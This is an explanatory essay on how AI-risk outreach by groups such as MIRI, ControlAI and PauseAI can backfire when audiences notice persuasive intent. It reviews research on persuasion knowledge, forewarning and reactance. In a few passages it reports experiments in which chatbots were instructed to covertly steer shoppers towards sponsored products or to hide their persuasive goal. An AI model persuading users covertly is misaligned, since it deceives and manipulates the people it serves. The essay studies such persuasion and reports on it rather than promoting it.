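# Why AI risk outreach can backfire when audiences detect persuasive intent

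## What counts as outreach, and what counts as backfiring

AI risk outreach is organised effort to make people more concerned about dangers from advanced AI, or to get them to act on that concern. Campaign groups, research nonprofits and student societies all do it. Much of it carries an extinction message, whose main claim is that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. People can judge such a message on its merits. They can also react to what they see as the speaker's aim of changing their beliefs or behaviour (persuasive intent), and that reaction sometimes works against the speaker. Psychologists have studied this reaction mostly in advertising and health campaigns, and there is little direct evidence from talk about AI.

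A physics student might enjoy a talk on AI risk by a funny speaker who takes hard questions, and decide that the argument is worth another look. Afterwards, an organiser mentions that the group wrote the talk to recruit members and counts the sign-ups each time. The argument hasn't changed, but the student may now go back over it, trying to work out whether each part was included because it is true or because it persuades people.

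The student may end up less worried about AI, or just as worried but warier of the group, or warier of anybody who raises the subject. People use "backfire" for all three outcomes. How much reason the student has to be wary depends partly on what the group wanted, and outreach groups want very different things.

### What outreach asks for

Public campaigns ask for little, at least at first. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced a campaign of up to $8 million to rally Americans behind AI rules, starting in five states. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligent AI, shows visitors to its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, a message about extinction and then a link for contacting their representative. The group partly credits thousands of such messages to representatives for the support of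 more than 125 UK lawmakers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley also asks people to write to their representative, and to pledge to join a march in Washington that will go ahead only if 100,000 others pledge too.

In recruitment-style outreach, organizers seek a larger, lasting commitment from the listener, such as joining a group, changing career or becoming an advocate. In early 2026, PauseAI, a grassroots group that wants a pause in AI development, invited American volunteers to train in lobbying, meet with their congressional offices and demonstrate outside the Capitol. Humans in Control, founded in January 2026, looks for people who can volunteer regularly, run a team and recruit others to it. Its volunteers give community presentations meant to "turn concern into action", which someone who came across one by chance could easily mistake for a lecture.

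Advocacy groups also pay online video creators, because the creators already have viewers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Watching takes only a few minutes, but viewers came for the creator, often for some other subject, and may learn about the payment afterwards.

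Talks, books and films take an hour or a few evenings, and the people behind them often want the audience to pass them on. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. On its first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) gave away 1,000 e-books and suggested sending copies to friends in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. In *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, MIRI staff asked supporters to review a documentary about AI and tell their families to watch it. They also said that MIRI's new daily news service covers jobs and privacy as well as extinction because they hope this will make readers who have not thought about extinction more inclined to engage with MIRI's view of it. Although they said this openly, a reader who comes for the jobs coverage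 and learns the reason later is still in roughly the student's position.

Student groups and career programmes ask for the most, since they ultimately hope people will make a career in the field. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, at the University of Virginia, advertised an interest meeting with dinner in August 2026, followed by introductory fellowships, then mentors and routes into careers. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, lists educational material on its *Field Building Projects* page as one way it encourages newcomers to join. For people who already have jobs, cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes that pay a stipend, cover costs or are free, including several specifically for career-changers. A bigger request probably makes people look harder for a motive, but this is a guess.

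### Four meanings of backfiring

In the strict sense, a message backfires when it moves opinion in the opposite direction to the one it argued for, an effect called a boomerang. For example, a listener who gave AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe before a talk warning of the risk gives it 10% afterwards. Health researchers count boomerangs as one of many unintended effects of campaigns. Cho and Salmon's 2007 list, which *A Systematic Scoping Review of Media Campaigns to Develop a Typology* summarises, has 11, including confusion, needless worry and a public that has stopped responding. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* links boomerangs mostly to emotionally charged situations, such as when the message contains insults or listeners have already announced their view in public. In the experiments on public announcements, people who had kept their view to themselves showed no boomerang.

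To detect a boomerang effect, researchers need opinions from before and after the message, and preferably a randomly chosen comparison group that heard something else. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 points. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but ten people are too few to show anything. The overall result appears to be the opposite of a boomerang, but the survey had no comparison group, the speaker co-wrote the paper, and 40 people answered before the talk but not after it. Some of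 those 40 may have left annoyed, as may some of the people who answered neither survey.

Whether a message appears to backfire also depends on which question researchers ask. *Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements Can Paradoxically Increase Intentions to Adopt Lifestyle Changes* reports that television drug adverts produced a weak boomerang on perceived effectiveness but raised viewers' intentions to adopt lifestyle changes by a comparable amount. If the researchers had asked only one of the two questions, they would have reported either a boomerang or an unexpected benefit.

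A message can also move people in the right direction, but less than it would have if they hadn't noticed the intent to persuade. Suppose the student's estimate would have risen from 20% to 30%, but instead rises only to 23%. A before-and-after survey would show the three-point gain but not the seven points lost. To measure that loss, researchers need to randomly assign people to hear one of two versions of the same talk, one with signs of persuasive intent and one without.

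This shortfall is easy to mistake for a boomerang. *Effectively Communicating About HIV and Other Health Disparities* includes, under the heading of boomerang effects, an experiment with mock news articles about deaths from colorectal cancer. Black readers were less inclined to get screened after an article that compared social groups than after one that stressed progress. The difference disappeared among readers with little mistrust of medicine. As described, though, the experiment only compares articles with each other, so it leaves open whether the article comparing social groups did worse than no article at all.

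(An advert can also just be weak. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, complained that MIRI's November 2026 campaign film asserts that superintelligence threatens everything people love and never argues why. If that is right, the film is a poor one for viewers who spot the intent and for viewers who don't, and nothing has backfired.)

Or the student might stay convinced about AI but stop believing the group. Source credibility is how expert and how trustworthy the audience thinks the speaker is, a division that goes back to Carl Hovland's research group at Yale. A student who learns that the group built its talk to recruit has some reason to doubt that the speaker would have mentioned an awkward fact, but no reason to doubt that the speaker understands machine learning. A survey about AI risk alone would make the evening look like a success. To detect the damage, researchers have to ask about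 expertise and trustworthiness separately, before and after the talk, and ideally again at the speaker's next message, when the lost trust starts to matter. Kestin and Soares asked their audience about risk, confidence and priorities, but not about the speaker.

The widest kind of damage affects people who took no part in the outreach. One speaker's conduct can lower trust in other AI safety groups, or in university researchers who publish on the same risks. To measure this, researchers would need to ask about trust in those other people, both among listeners who met the offending speaker and among similar listeners who did not. This is hard to do, and people can easily assert the harm without doing it. In the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit called the Center for AI & Digital Policy, argues that money flowing into opposing AI camps has polarised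 the field, so that policymakers either lean into AI safety or push back against it. Her remark is an informed opinion about harm to a whole field, not a measurement, and it concerns money on both sides rather than a particular speaker.

### An invented example with 1,000 listeners

In a made-up example, 1,000 people hear a talk, and a questionnaire measures each person's concern about AI from 0 to 100. The 700 who don't notice any persuasive intent become more concerned, by 6 points each. The 300 who do notice become less concerned, by 4 points each, and some of them may do so because of reactance, the motivation to restore a freedom that one feels is being threatened. The gains total 4,200 points and the losses 1,200, for a net gain of 3,000, or 3 points per person. The organisers see that concern has risen overall and schedule another talk.

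If *p* is the share of the audience that notices, the average change is 6(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 6 − 10*p*, which is zero at *p* = 0.6. So the campaign raises average concern as long as fewer than 60% of listeners notice.

The talk has still backfired in two of the senses above. There is a boomerang among the 300 who noticed, and if they would otherwise have risen by 6 points like everyone else, noticing has halved the talk's effect. But they may have been sceptics already and would have disliked the talk anyway, in which case hiding the intent would have gained the organisers less than the calculation suggests, or nothing. The break-even point also depends on there being a boomerang. If the 300 had stayed where they were, the average rise would be 4.2 points, and it could not fall below zero however many people noticed.

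An average counts every listener equally, but some listeners have more political influence than others. Suppose the 300 include the reporters, officials and AI researchers in the audience. A reporter's opinion reaches readers, an official may decide whether a bill gets a hearing, and both consult AI researchers about whether the warnings are sound. If each of the 300 has 3.5 times the influence of each of the 700, the losses cancel the gains (300 × 4 × 3.5 = 4,200) and the talk has no net benefit.

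There is some reason to expect more bad reactions from these people. Reporters and officials deal with persuaders all day, so they probably have more persuasion knowledge, which is what people know or believe about persuaders' motives and tactics and how to respond to them. Many officials and researchers have also taken a public position on AI, and public commitment is one of the conditions under which experimenters on other subjects have found boomerangs. Neither point is based on measurements of how such people respond to AI risk outreach.

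### How to read effect sizes

Whether 3 points on a 100-point scale is a lot depends on how much people's scores vary. Researchers therefore divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. The result is the standardised mean difference, usually written *d*. If concern scores have a standard deviation of 20, the invented talk has a *d* of 3/20, or 0.15, compared with a group whose concern did not change. If the scores are also bell-shaped, the average listener would score higher than about 56% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected if the talk had no effect. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though a small effect on ten million viewers may matter more than a large one on a seminar group.

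A correlation, written *r*, describes how closely two measurements go together across people. It runs from −1, where one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, to +1, where both rise together in a perfect straight line. At 0 there is no straight-line relation. Kestin and Soares found a correlation of −0.38, calculated on ranks, between how much people had already heard about AI risk and how far their estimates rose, so people who had heard more tended to raise their estimates less. For two bell-shaped measures, a correlation of that size means that a little over 60 in every 100 people with above-average familiarity would raise their estimates by less than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The correlation doesn't explain the pattern. Well-read listeners may have heard the argument before, or they may have disliked something in how the speakers put it.

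For small effects and groups of equal size, *r* is about half of *d*, so an *r* of 0.10 and a *d* of 0.20 represent effects of about the same size.

A meta-analysis combines many studies of one question. Reviewers search for every study that meets their rules, convert the results into a common unit such as *r* or *d*, and average them, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Careful reviewers publish their rules first, so that they cannot later pick the studies that suit them. *Do descriptive norms messaging interventions backfire?* (Kuang, Delea and colleagues, 2020) sets out such rules for a review of messages that tell people how common a behaviour is. Kuang and colleagues worried that people who already behave well sometimes slip back after hearing such a message.

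When studies disagree, their average can mislead. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies that compared AI systems with human persuaders. On average the two were about equally persuasive, but the results varied widely, mostly with the AI model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message, so the average may fit few of the individual comparisons. Similarly, an average boomerang effect near zero could occur because the studies found no effect, or because half found that the message persuaded people and the rest found that it backfired.

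Tadepalli also argues that the strong persuasion by AI seen in experiments has not shown up outside them, which is a reason to be careful about applying a laboratory effect to a real campaign. AI risk outreach requires a further inference, because an average from studies of adverts and health leaflets may be reliable for those materials without applying to a message about extinction.

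## How audiences recognise a persuasion attempt

The result of the invented talk depended on how many of the 1,000 listeners noticed that the speaker was trying to persuade them. Most research on who notices persuasion attempts, and when, is about shops and adverts.

Much of the research on how audiences recognise persuasion attempts builds on *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), which argued that earlier theories had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. In this model, the people being persuaded also have goals, and use this knowledge to pursue them.

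### What the listener already knows

A listener brings three kinds of knowledge to a persuasion attempt. Topic knowledge is about the subject. For example, a physics student at a talk on AI risk may already know how engineers train neural networks. Agent knowledge is about the speaker, such as a belief that she used to work at an AI company and now runs a campaign. Persuasion knowledge covers which tactics people use to persuade and why, how well the tactics work and whether they are fair. The speaker also has topic and persuasion knowledge, along with beliefs about the audience.

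People who know little about a topic can't check an argument directly, so they presumably rely more on what they know about the speaker and about persuasion, asking who this person is and why she is saying this. Most people know more about headphones than about how an AI system might escape human control. Persuasion knowledge may therefore matter more for AI risk than for the products on which researchers have mostly studied it, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

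Listeners can become suspicious when they recognise a familiar tactic, whether or not the speaker is trying to manipulate them. A speaker who cares only about the truth but happens to open with a story that recruiters also like can arouse the same suspicion as a recruiter, while a manipulator who avoids every familiar tactic may arouse no suspicion at all.

### Change of meaning

A listener may decide that a feature of the message is there to persuade. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant whose page on the review site Yelp lacks a hygiene inspection grade. A reader who has never thought about why a business might leave out information takes the gap for an oversight or a glitch, while one who has may take it for a deliberate trick and may discount the rest of the page too.

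The physics student goes through something similar when the organiser mentions the sign-up count. The speaker's patience with hard questions, which looked like honesty during the talk, could now look like a technique for seeming honest. The student can reinterpret almost any good behaviour this way, so more of it won't necessarily help the speaker.

Once people recognise an action as a persuasion tactic, they can go on seeing it that way in later encounters. For example, a shopper who hears several salespeople stress how much they have in common with her may come to treat such remarks as a tactic wherever she hears them. People can also learn to recognise a tactic second-hand, for instance from an article that describes some action as a sales tactic. But people tend to think they are harder to persuade than their peers, so they may learn that a tactic works on others and still fall for it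 themselves.

Suspicion can also spread from one persuader to others. The review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes consumers who generalise from one bad experience to a stereotype such as "all advertising is untruthful". Similarly, a student who hears one over-rehearsed talk might conclude that everyone who warns about AI has an ulterior motive. This is plausible, but the finding is about advertising, and people may draw finer distinctions between those who warn about AI.

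Claims to virtue are a closer parallel to AI risk outreach than product adverts are. Nielsen, Bellger and Siems apply the model to "washing", where customers suspect that a company's good deeds are for show. They argue that once customers suspect this, the company's messages about its good deeds do harm instead of good. Their paper doesn't test the model in this setting.

### Coping can mean joining

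Friestad and Wright use the word "coping" for whatever the listener does next to stay in control and reach their own goals, which may include rejecting the message. In 2004 the marketing researchers Amna Kirmani and Margaret Campbell identified 15 ways in which consumers respond to persuaders. Some are defensive, such as reading up beforehand, bringing a friend along or walking away. In others, consumers use the persuader to get what they want, by testing whether a salesperson knows the product, explaining what they are looking for or accepting help.

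A student who realises that the AI safety group is recruiting might ask the speaker for the best argument against her own view, bring a sceptical friend to the next meeting, or sign up because they had been looking for a group like this. So the organisers don't necessarily lose every listener who notices. The invented example was pessimistic in assuming that all 300 who noticed became less concerned.

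### Motive and spare attention

People who know about sales tactics don't always use that knowledge. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that whether people use it depends on how easily an ulterior motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have free. They reasoned that people form a first impression automatically (the salesperson is nice) and correct it only with some effort (she wants the commission).

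Campbell and Kirmani used flattery to test when people recognise a persuasion attempt, according to *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, a summary by the data scientist Chen Xing. A salesperson complimented a shopper either before the purchase, when it could help close the sale, or afterwards, when any gain was less obvious. Some participants were the target of the flattery and had to keep up the interaction, while others only observed. The researchers compared how sincere each group thought the salesperson was and looked for suspicious thoughts.

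When the compliment came before the purchase, targets and observers both suspected a motive and judged the salesperson less sincere. When it came afterwards, observers were still suspicious, but targets were less so and rated the salesperson more sincere than observers did.

This is surprising, since the target is the one with money at stake. Campbell and Kirmani also made busy targets suspicious by first bringing persuasive motives to mind with material unrelated to the sale. That fits better with a lack of spare attention than with a wish to believe compliments, since the reminder did nothing to make the compliment less pleasant. Reminders about tactics in general did not have this effect, so a person may know plenty of sales tricks and still need a reason to wonder what a particular salesperson wants.

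Researchers disagree somewhat about whether recognition takes effort. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* cites evidence that people can use persuasion knowledge automatically and unconsciously. Recognition could be automatic for a familiar advert but take thought for an unfamiliar approach. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, suggest that dual-process theories, which separate quick automatic judgement from slower deliberate thinking, could help explain this. They conclude that researchers have been better at demonstrating effects of persuasion knowledge than at explaining them.

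If attention does matter, people attending an AI risk talk are in roughly the target's position, especially if the argument is new to them and hard to follow. Someone who watches the recording later is more like an observer, because they can pause it and don't have to be polite to the speaker. An organiser who asks attendees whether they felt pressured may therefore get more favourable answers than online viewers would give. This is an inference from findings about a salesperson's compliments, and people who watch recordings also differ from attendees in other ways.

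### How often people miss it

Recent experiments with chatbots suggest that many people miss persuasion, sometimes even when it isn't well hidden. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers had AI models steer shoppers towards sponsored products. When the model was instructed to conceal its intent, 9.5% of participants detected the bias, compared with about 18% without that instruction. Among people who had read an explicit warning and saw prominent labels throughout, only about 35% detected it. After the researchers revealed the persuasion to everyone, the share choosing sponsored products fell by only about five percentage points in each of these groups.

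*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports a longer field experiment from 2026. Participants whose chatbot covertly tried to persuade them rated it about 0.13 points higher than the control group rated theirs, on a five-point scale of whether it was "trying to persuade" them. They trusted the platform about as much as the control group and used it about as often, but were slightly less willing to continue using it.

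Audiences can recognise persuasive intent much more easily in a speaker whose first slide names a campaign group than in a chatbot with secret instructions. They therefore probably recognise it more often at AI risk talks than in conversations with such chatbots, though how much more often is unknown.

### Four cues in an AI risk talk

Campbell and Kirmani studied salespeople, so applying their work to AI risk outreach takes some guesswork. A talk could reveal persuasive intent in many ways, but four seem likely to be common.

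Suppose the student hears the speaker's best analogy again on a podcast, from someone else, in nearly the same words. The analogy, which had sounded like the speaker's own thought, now sounds scripted. There may be an innocent explanation, such as both speakers having read the same book, but it helps only if the student thinks of it. A familiar script might also be a weak cue by itself, since reminders about tactics had little effect in Campbell and Kirmani's experiments. The student can infer from it that the speaker prepared, as most good speakers do, but not what she wants.

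Sudden warmth is the closest match to the experiments. An organiser who praises a student's question and then mentions a fellowship acts much like the salesperson who flatters the shopper before the sale. The same praise would probably seem more sincere if it came a week after the student had turned the fellowship down. Students may also notice if organisers are warm only to the people they hope to recruit.

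Urgency is harder for the speaker to avoid. Shoppers distrust offers that are only open "for a limited time", and a speaker who thinks there may be just a few years left to prevent a catastrophe has to say something that sounds similar. A shop sets its own deadline, whereas the speaker is making a forecast, for which she may have good reasons. A listener who knows little about the topic may not be able to tell these apart, particularly if the forecast comes just before a request to apply by Friday.

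A talk about human extinction could plausibly also make listeners warier of the speaker, by leading them to concentrate more on avoiding losses than on making gains. Kirmani and Zhu (2007), in *Regulatory Focus and the Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, found that people with this "prevention focus" are more alert to manipulation. Other people reacted similarly when they had been made suspicious beforehand. But the experiments concerned product advertising, and fear may leave people with less attention for the speaker's motives.

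A sign-up form at the end of a talk makes the persuasive motive obvious when the audience has stopped concentrating on the argument and has attention to spare. By Campbell and Kirmani's account, that is when people are most likely to revise their impression of the speaker. If the organisers mention the form at the start, the audience listens to the whole talk with the motive in mind, and psychologists have studied that kind of forewarning separately. But mailing lists are so common at the end of public lectures that many people won't think about the form.

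How hard the organisers seem to be trying probably matters too. Shoppers tend to take heavy advertising as a sign that a company believes in its product, but past a certain point they start to wonder what is wrong with the product. *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge* (Eisend and Tarrahi, 2022) likewise reports a nonlinear relation between marketers' actions and consumers' persuasion knowledge. A student group that offers free pizza may look organised, but if it adds free books and a paid trip to a retreat, it may look as though it wants something, even if the retreat is excellent.

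### What recognition costs the speaker

*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis by Eisend and Tarrahi, provides the broadest evidence on the consequences and covers research since the persuasion knowledge model first appeared. In most results, persuasion knowledge increased coping responses and lowered people's opinions of what the marketer was doing. But the findings varied considerably, so the typical result is a poor guide to any single campaign. A narrower meta-analysis by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, covering 61 papers on disclosing sponsored content, found that disclosure increased recognition and resistance, and lowered credibility and people's opinions of the brand and the source.

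These results are mostly about selling things. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment closer to political campaigning. Each of 1,500 British adults had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Everyone knew that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. A random third saw no label, another third saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and the rest saw that label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and an order not to reveal its goal.

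This comparison can detect a shortfall because everyone used the same chatbot and only the signs of persuasive intent differed. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with the instructions. Learning about the intent therefore halved the effect but did not reverse it. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, those who saw the instructions were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them (*d* = 0.49). They also argued back more in their heads and thought worse of the campaign's methods, but did not become noticeably angrier.

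The instructions made a large difference even to people who already knew that a campaign was behind the conversation. Perhaps listeners can know that a speaker belongs to a campaign without thinking about it while she talks, which would fit Campbell and Kirmani's results. But the card also revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that they cannot separate the effects of the intent, the method and the concealment. A campaigner who has concealed nothing might lose less than half. The researchers also chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, so the results may not apply to AI risk.

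### A problem with the measurements

Some of the apparent negative effect of persuasion knowledge may come from how researchers measure it. *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents*, a study of product placement in an MTV programme, is a typical case. The researchers measured "conceptual persuasion knowledge" by asking viewers whether an item about a brand of shoes was advertising, and whether its purpose was to sell the shoes or influence viewers. They measured "attitudinal persuasion knowledge" by asking whether the item was honest, trustworthy, convincing and credible, then reversing the scores so that viewers who found it dishonest scored higher.

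The items on honesty came partly from a scale of source trustworthiness. Researchers who measure persuasion knowledge this way and then find that it goes with low source credibility have come close to measuring the same thing twice. A viewer who knows that a video is an advert but thinks it is honest gets a high conceptual score and a low attitudinal one. *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents' Knowledge* cites several studies in which recognising an advert made people more sceptical of it, so recognition and scepticism are related. Researchers still need to measure them separately to find out when recognition does no harm.

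The way researchers prompt people to think about persuasion causes a similar problem. In *Priming Skepticism*, Mathew Isaac and Kent Grayson argue that many experimenters have used sceptical material to do this, assuming that persuasion knowledge and scepticism go together. Participants who have just read about marketers' tricks will probably be suspicious of the next advert, but that may be because of what they read.

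Both problems matter when evaluating an AI risk talk. Evaluators should ask "Was the speaker trying to change your mind?" and "Was the speaker honest?" as separate questions, and should not put either one after a paragraph about cults or propaganda. Isaac and Calder also want researchers to look beyond traditional advertising and study content marketing, in which companies publish articles or videos that people might want for their own sake. Much AI risk outreach, with its newsletters and documentaries, is more like content marketing than television advertising.

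### When seeing the tactic raises trust

Isaac and Grayson had already shown that recognising a persuasion attempt can help the persuader. In the four studies in their 2017 paper, *Beyond Skepticism*, thinking about persuasion could make a message more credible. They began by asking more than 400 consumers about 20 sales and advertising tactics, according to Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017), an article from Grayson's business school. Consumers thought well of quite a few tactics, especially promises to match a competitor's price or give a full refund. Limited-time offers ranked near the bottom, as did comparisons between the product and something unrelated, such as a precious jewel.

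The researchers then showed people an advert for headphones. They asked one group to consider why the company might have chosen its approach, and a control group to think about what they look for in headphones. The first group liked the advert more than the control group did if it quoted positive reviews from industry experts, but not if it used paid actors to give testimonials.

This makes sense if persuasion knowledge includes beliefs about which tactics deserve trust. Someone who asks why a company quotes independent reviewers may conclude that it has good reviews. Alternatively, people who thought about the approach may have paid more attention to the reviews, while the control group was thinking about sound quality. Either way, thinking about how the advert worked did not make people more suspicious of it. However, the stakes were low, and nobody asked the participants to join anything.

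For AI risk outreach, the result suggests that speakers don't have to hide that they want to persuade, provided that what they do would still look reasonable to someone thinking about why they do it. Grayson suggests that people may trust price matching because they can verify it more easily than whether a celebrity really drinks a certain brand of coffee. A speaker can similarly name the document in which an AI company describes how its model misbehaved in a test, so that the student can look it up. She can also take questions from people who disagree with her and give them time to follow up. If the student then wonders why she did these things, one likely answer is that she expects her claims to hold up when checked.

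With evidence of this sort, a student can check what a model did in a test, but nobody can check in the same way whether a future system would kill everyone. The student may accept every citation and still suspect the speaker of making a leap at the end. Quoting experts helps to fill that gap only if the audience regards them as independent. If the student learns that the experts advise the group that organised the talk, the experts may start to seem more like the paid actors in the headphone advert.

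Audiences can also come to see openness as a persuasion tactic. A student who learns that an outreach group trains its speakers to concede a point early may discount the next concession they hear. They would have less reason to discount a citation, because they can check it regardless of why the speaker included it.

Grayson also told Kellogg Insight that marketers can worry too much about suspicion and work hard to prevent a reaction their customers would not have had. An AI safety group could make the same mistake by cutting expert quotations from a talk for fear of seeming manipulative, when the audience would have found them useful.

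## How recognition turns into resistance

People who react badly to persuasive intent may be thinking harder about why the speaker is wrong, which is how many psychologists explain the effect of warning an audience in advance. Or they may resent the pressure and want to show that nobody can make up their minds for them, as reactance theory proposes. Almost all the experiments concern university policies, health or consumer products rather than AI.

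### Warning people in advance

Forewarning means learning of a speaker's position, or of her intent to persuade you, before you hear her message. The physics student learns the speaker's position from a poster titled "Why AI could kill us all", and her intent from a friend who mentions that the group wants new members.

Petty and Cacioppo (1979), in *Effects of Forwarning of Persuasive Intent and Involvement on Cognitive Responses*, warned some undergraduates, but not others, that a message was meant to persuade them. The message argued for a new university policy that would take effect either soon enough to affect the students or only in the distant future. Warned students argued back more, had fewer favourable thoughts and were less persuaded, and the warning made more difference when the policy would affect them. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, calculated that the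 warning's effect on opinion was a *d* of −1.32 for students the policy would affect and −0.17 for the rest. The larger estimate is based on only 41 students, and the true effect for that group could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to −2.0.

Two years earlier, the same pair had told students a speaker's topic and position, and asked them to write down their thoughts before the message. In both experiments of this kind, warned students ended up further from the speaker's position than students who had received neither warning nor message (*d* of about −0.75), which is a boomerang effect in the strict sense. But writing down their thoughts probably helped the students prepare counterarguments, and few people do that before going to a talk.

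Wood and Quinn combined these experiments with others from the 1960s to the 1990s, in which speakers took positions that the participants disagreed with. In 20 studies, researchers asked for opinions after the warning but before the message, and warned people had already moved towards the speaker's position (*d* = 0.37). Wood and Quinn think that people who expect to be persuaded change their opinions somewhat beforehand so that they won't feel gullible later. The shift was large when participants expected to hear from an expert (0.71) and absent when they expected a peer (−0.04). It almost disappeared when researchers said they had cancelled the message (0.08). In three studies of topics with immediate consequences for the participants, people instead moved away from the speaker's position (−0.31).

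After hearing the message, people who had been warned agreed with it less than people who had not (*d* = −0.38, 17 studies). They still agreed somewhat more than people who had received neither warning nor message (*d* = 0.21, seven studies), although those results varied so much that the true average could be zero. So a warning typically weakened the message's effect without reversing it, as the chatbot's instructions did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

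The early shift makes before-and-after surveys harder to interpret. The people Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard had come to hear a speaker whose book stated his view on its cover. Some may have moved towards that view before they filled in the first questionnaire, in which case the survey understates how far the whole event moved them. Listeners with more at stake, such as AI researchers, may have moved away from it.

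The content of the warning made little difference to how much people resisted afterwards. The table gives Wood and Quinn's average values of *d*, where positive numbers mean movement towards the speaker's position.

| What people learned in advance | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive intent only | – | −0.45 (5 studies) |
| Topic and position | 0.22 (8 studies) | −0.42 (7 studies) |
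| Intent, topic and position | 0.42 (8 studies) | −0.39 (3 studies) |
| Topic only | 0.11 (3 studies) | – |

If these averages carry over to AI, an organiser who advertises the speaker's position gains little by hiding the wish to persuade, since the position alone seems to put people on guard. But the averages come from different experiments on different subjects. Hass and Grady (1975), in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, compared kinds of warning within one experiment. A warning of persuasive intent caused resistance whether it came ten minutes or immediately before the message, while a warning of topic and position caused resistance only when it came ten minutes before. They concluded that the two warnings may work through different mechanisms. Wood and Quinn left this experiment out of their comparison because it used more than one kind of warning.

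### Arguing back

People who know a speaker's position can use a ten-minute gap before the message to think of objections. Much of the other evidence also suggests that warned audiences resist by thinking. When researchers distracted participants between the warning and the message, the warning no longer had a clear effect. When they asked participants to list their thoughts, resistance was stronger than usual (−0.64). A delay increased resistance in three studies on subjects that participants had reason to care about, but it had little effect on people who had no motive to use the time.

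The effect of a warning differed most between topics that had immediate consequences for the participants and topics that didn't. In the six experiments that varied this, the average effect was −0.92 with such consequences and −0.01 without them.

Many people who hear about AI risk may be closer to the second group because they don't expect it to affect them this year, even though the subject is human extinction. Warning them that the speaker intends to persuade them might then barely increase their resistance. But the speaker is usually trying to convince them that AI will affect them soon. If she succeeds in her first ten minutes, she may put them in the frame of mind in which warned audiences resist most.

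People who already worry about AI have less of an opposing view to defend. Wood and Quinn found four studies in which participants were warned to expect a more extreme version of a view they already held. The warning had no clear effect on their opinions before the message (−0.10). The four studies provide no results for after the message, when a worried listener might still object to being told to worry more.

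Researchers disagree about whether warned people also feel reactance. Petty and Cacioppo predicted their 1979 result from reactance theory, reasoning that people guard their freedom of opinion more closely on matters that affect them. Wood and Quinn think the evidence as a whole fits the theory poorly. People who resent attempts to control their opinions should resist most when a speaker announces that she wants to change them, but warnings of intent produced no more resistance than warnings of position. Before the message, warnings that mentioned intent even produced more agreement.

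However, Wood and Quinn admit that they had to infer participants' motives from their final opinions, because few of the experimenters measured what participants felt. Fukada, one of the few who did, reported in 1986 that warned participants were more concerned about having their opinions manipulated. That sounds like reactance, but a person who worries about manipulation can also think of good objections.

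A third explanation is that listeners find a speaker less believable once they know she wants to convince them. Briñol, Cárdaba and colleagues (2015) discuss this alongside reactance in *La advertencia del intento persuasivo en contextos publicitarios*. In their own experiment, 118 psychology students saw six pictures of a girl running through a house and eating a yoghurt. Half of the students learned that the pictures were an advert, and overall this made no difference to how much they liked the yoghurt. Among students who saw the pictures in a jumbled order, those who knew they were an advert liked the yoghurt more, perhaps because they had some idea of what the pictures were for.

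### Brehm's theory of reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) describes the process as a sequence. A person believes they are free to do, feel or think something, and then something threatens that freedom by making it harder to exercise. The threat arouses reactance, and the person tries to restore the freedom. Reactance is stronger when the freedom matters more to the person.

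The most direct way to restore a freedom is to exercise it, as when somebody reads a leaflet against drinking and pours a drink. This is called a boomerang. Zhao and Fink note in *Proattitudinal versus counterattitudinal messages* that researchers have paid little attention to how boomerangs in belief come about. People can also restore a freedom indirectly. The leaflet's reader might decide that the people behind it are fools, deny that drinking is a problem, smoke a cigarette instead, or enjoy watching other people drink. An outreach group could therefore lose credibility through reactance even if nobody became less worried about AI.

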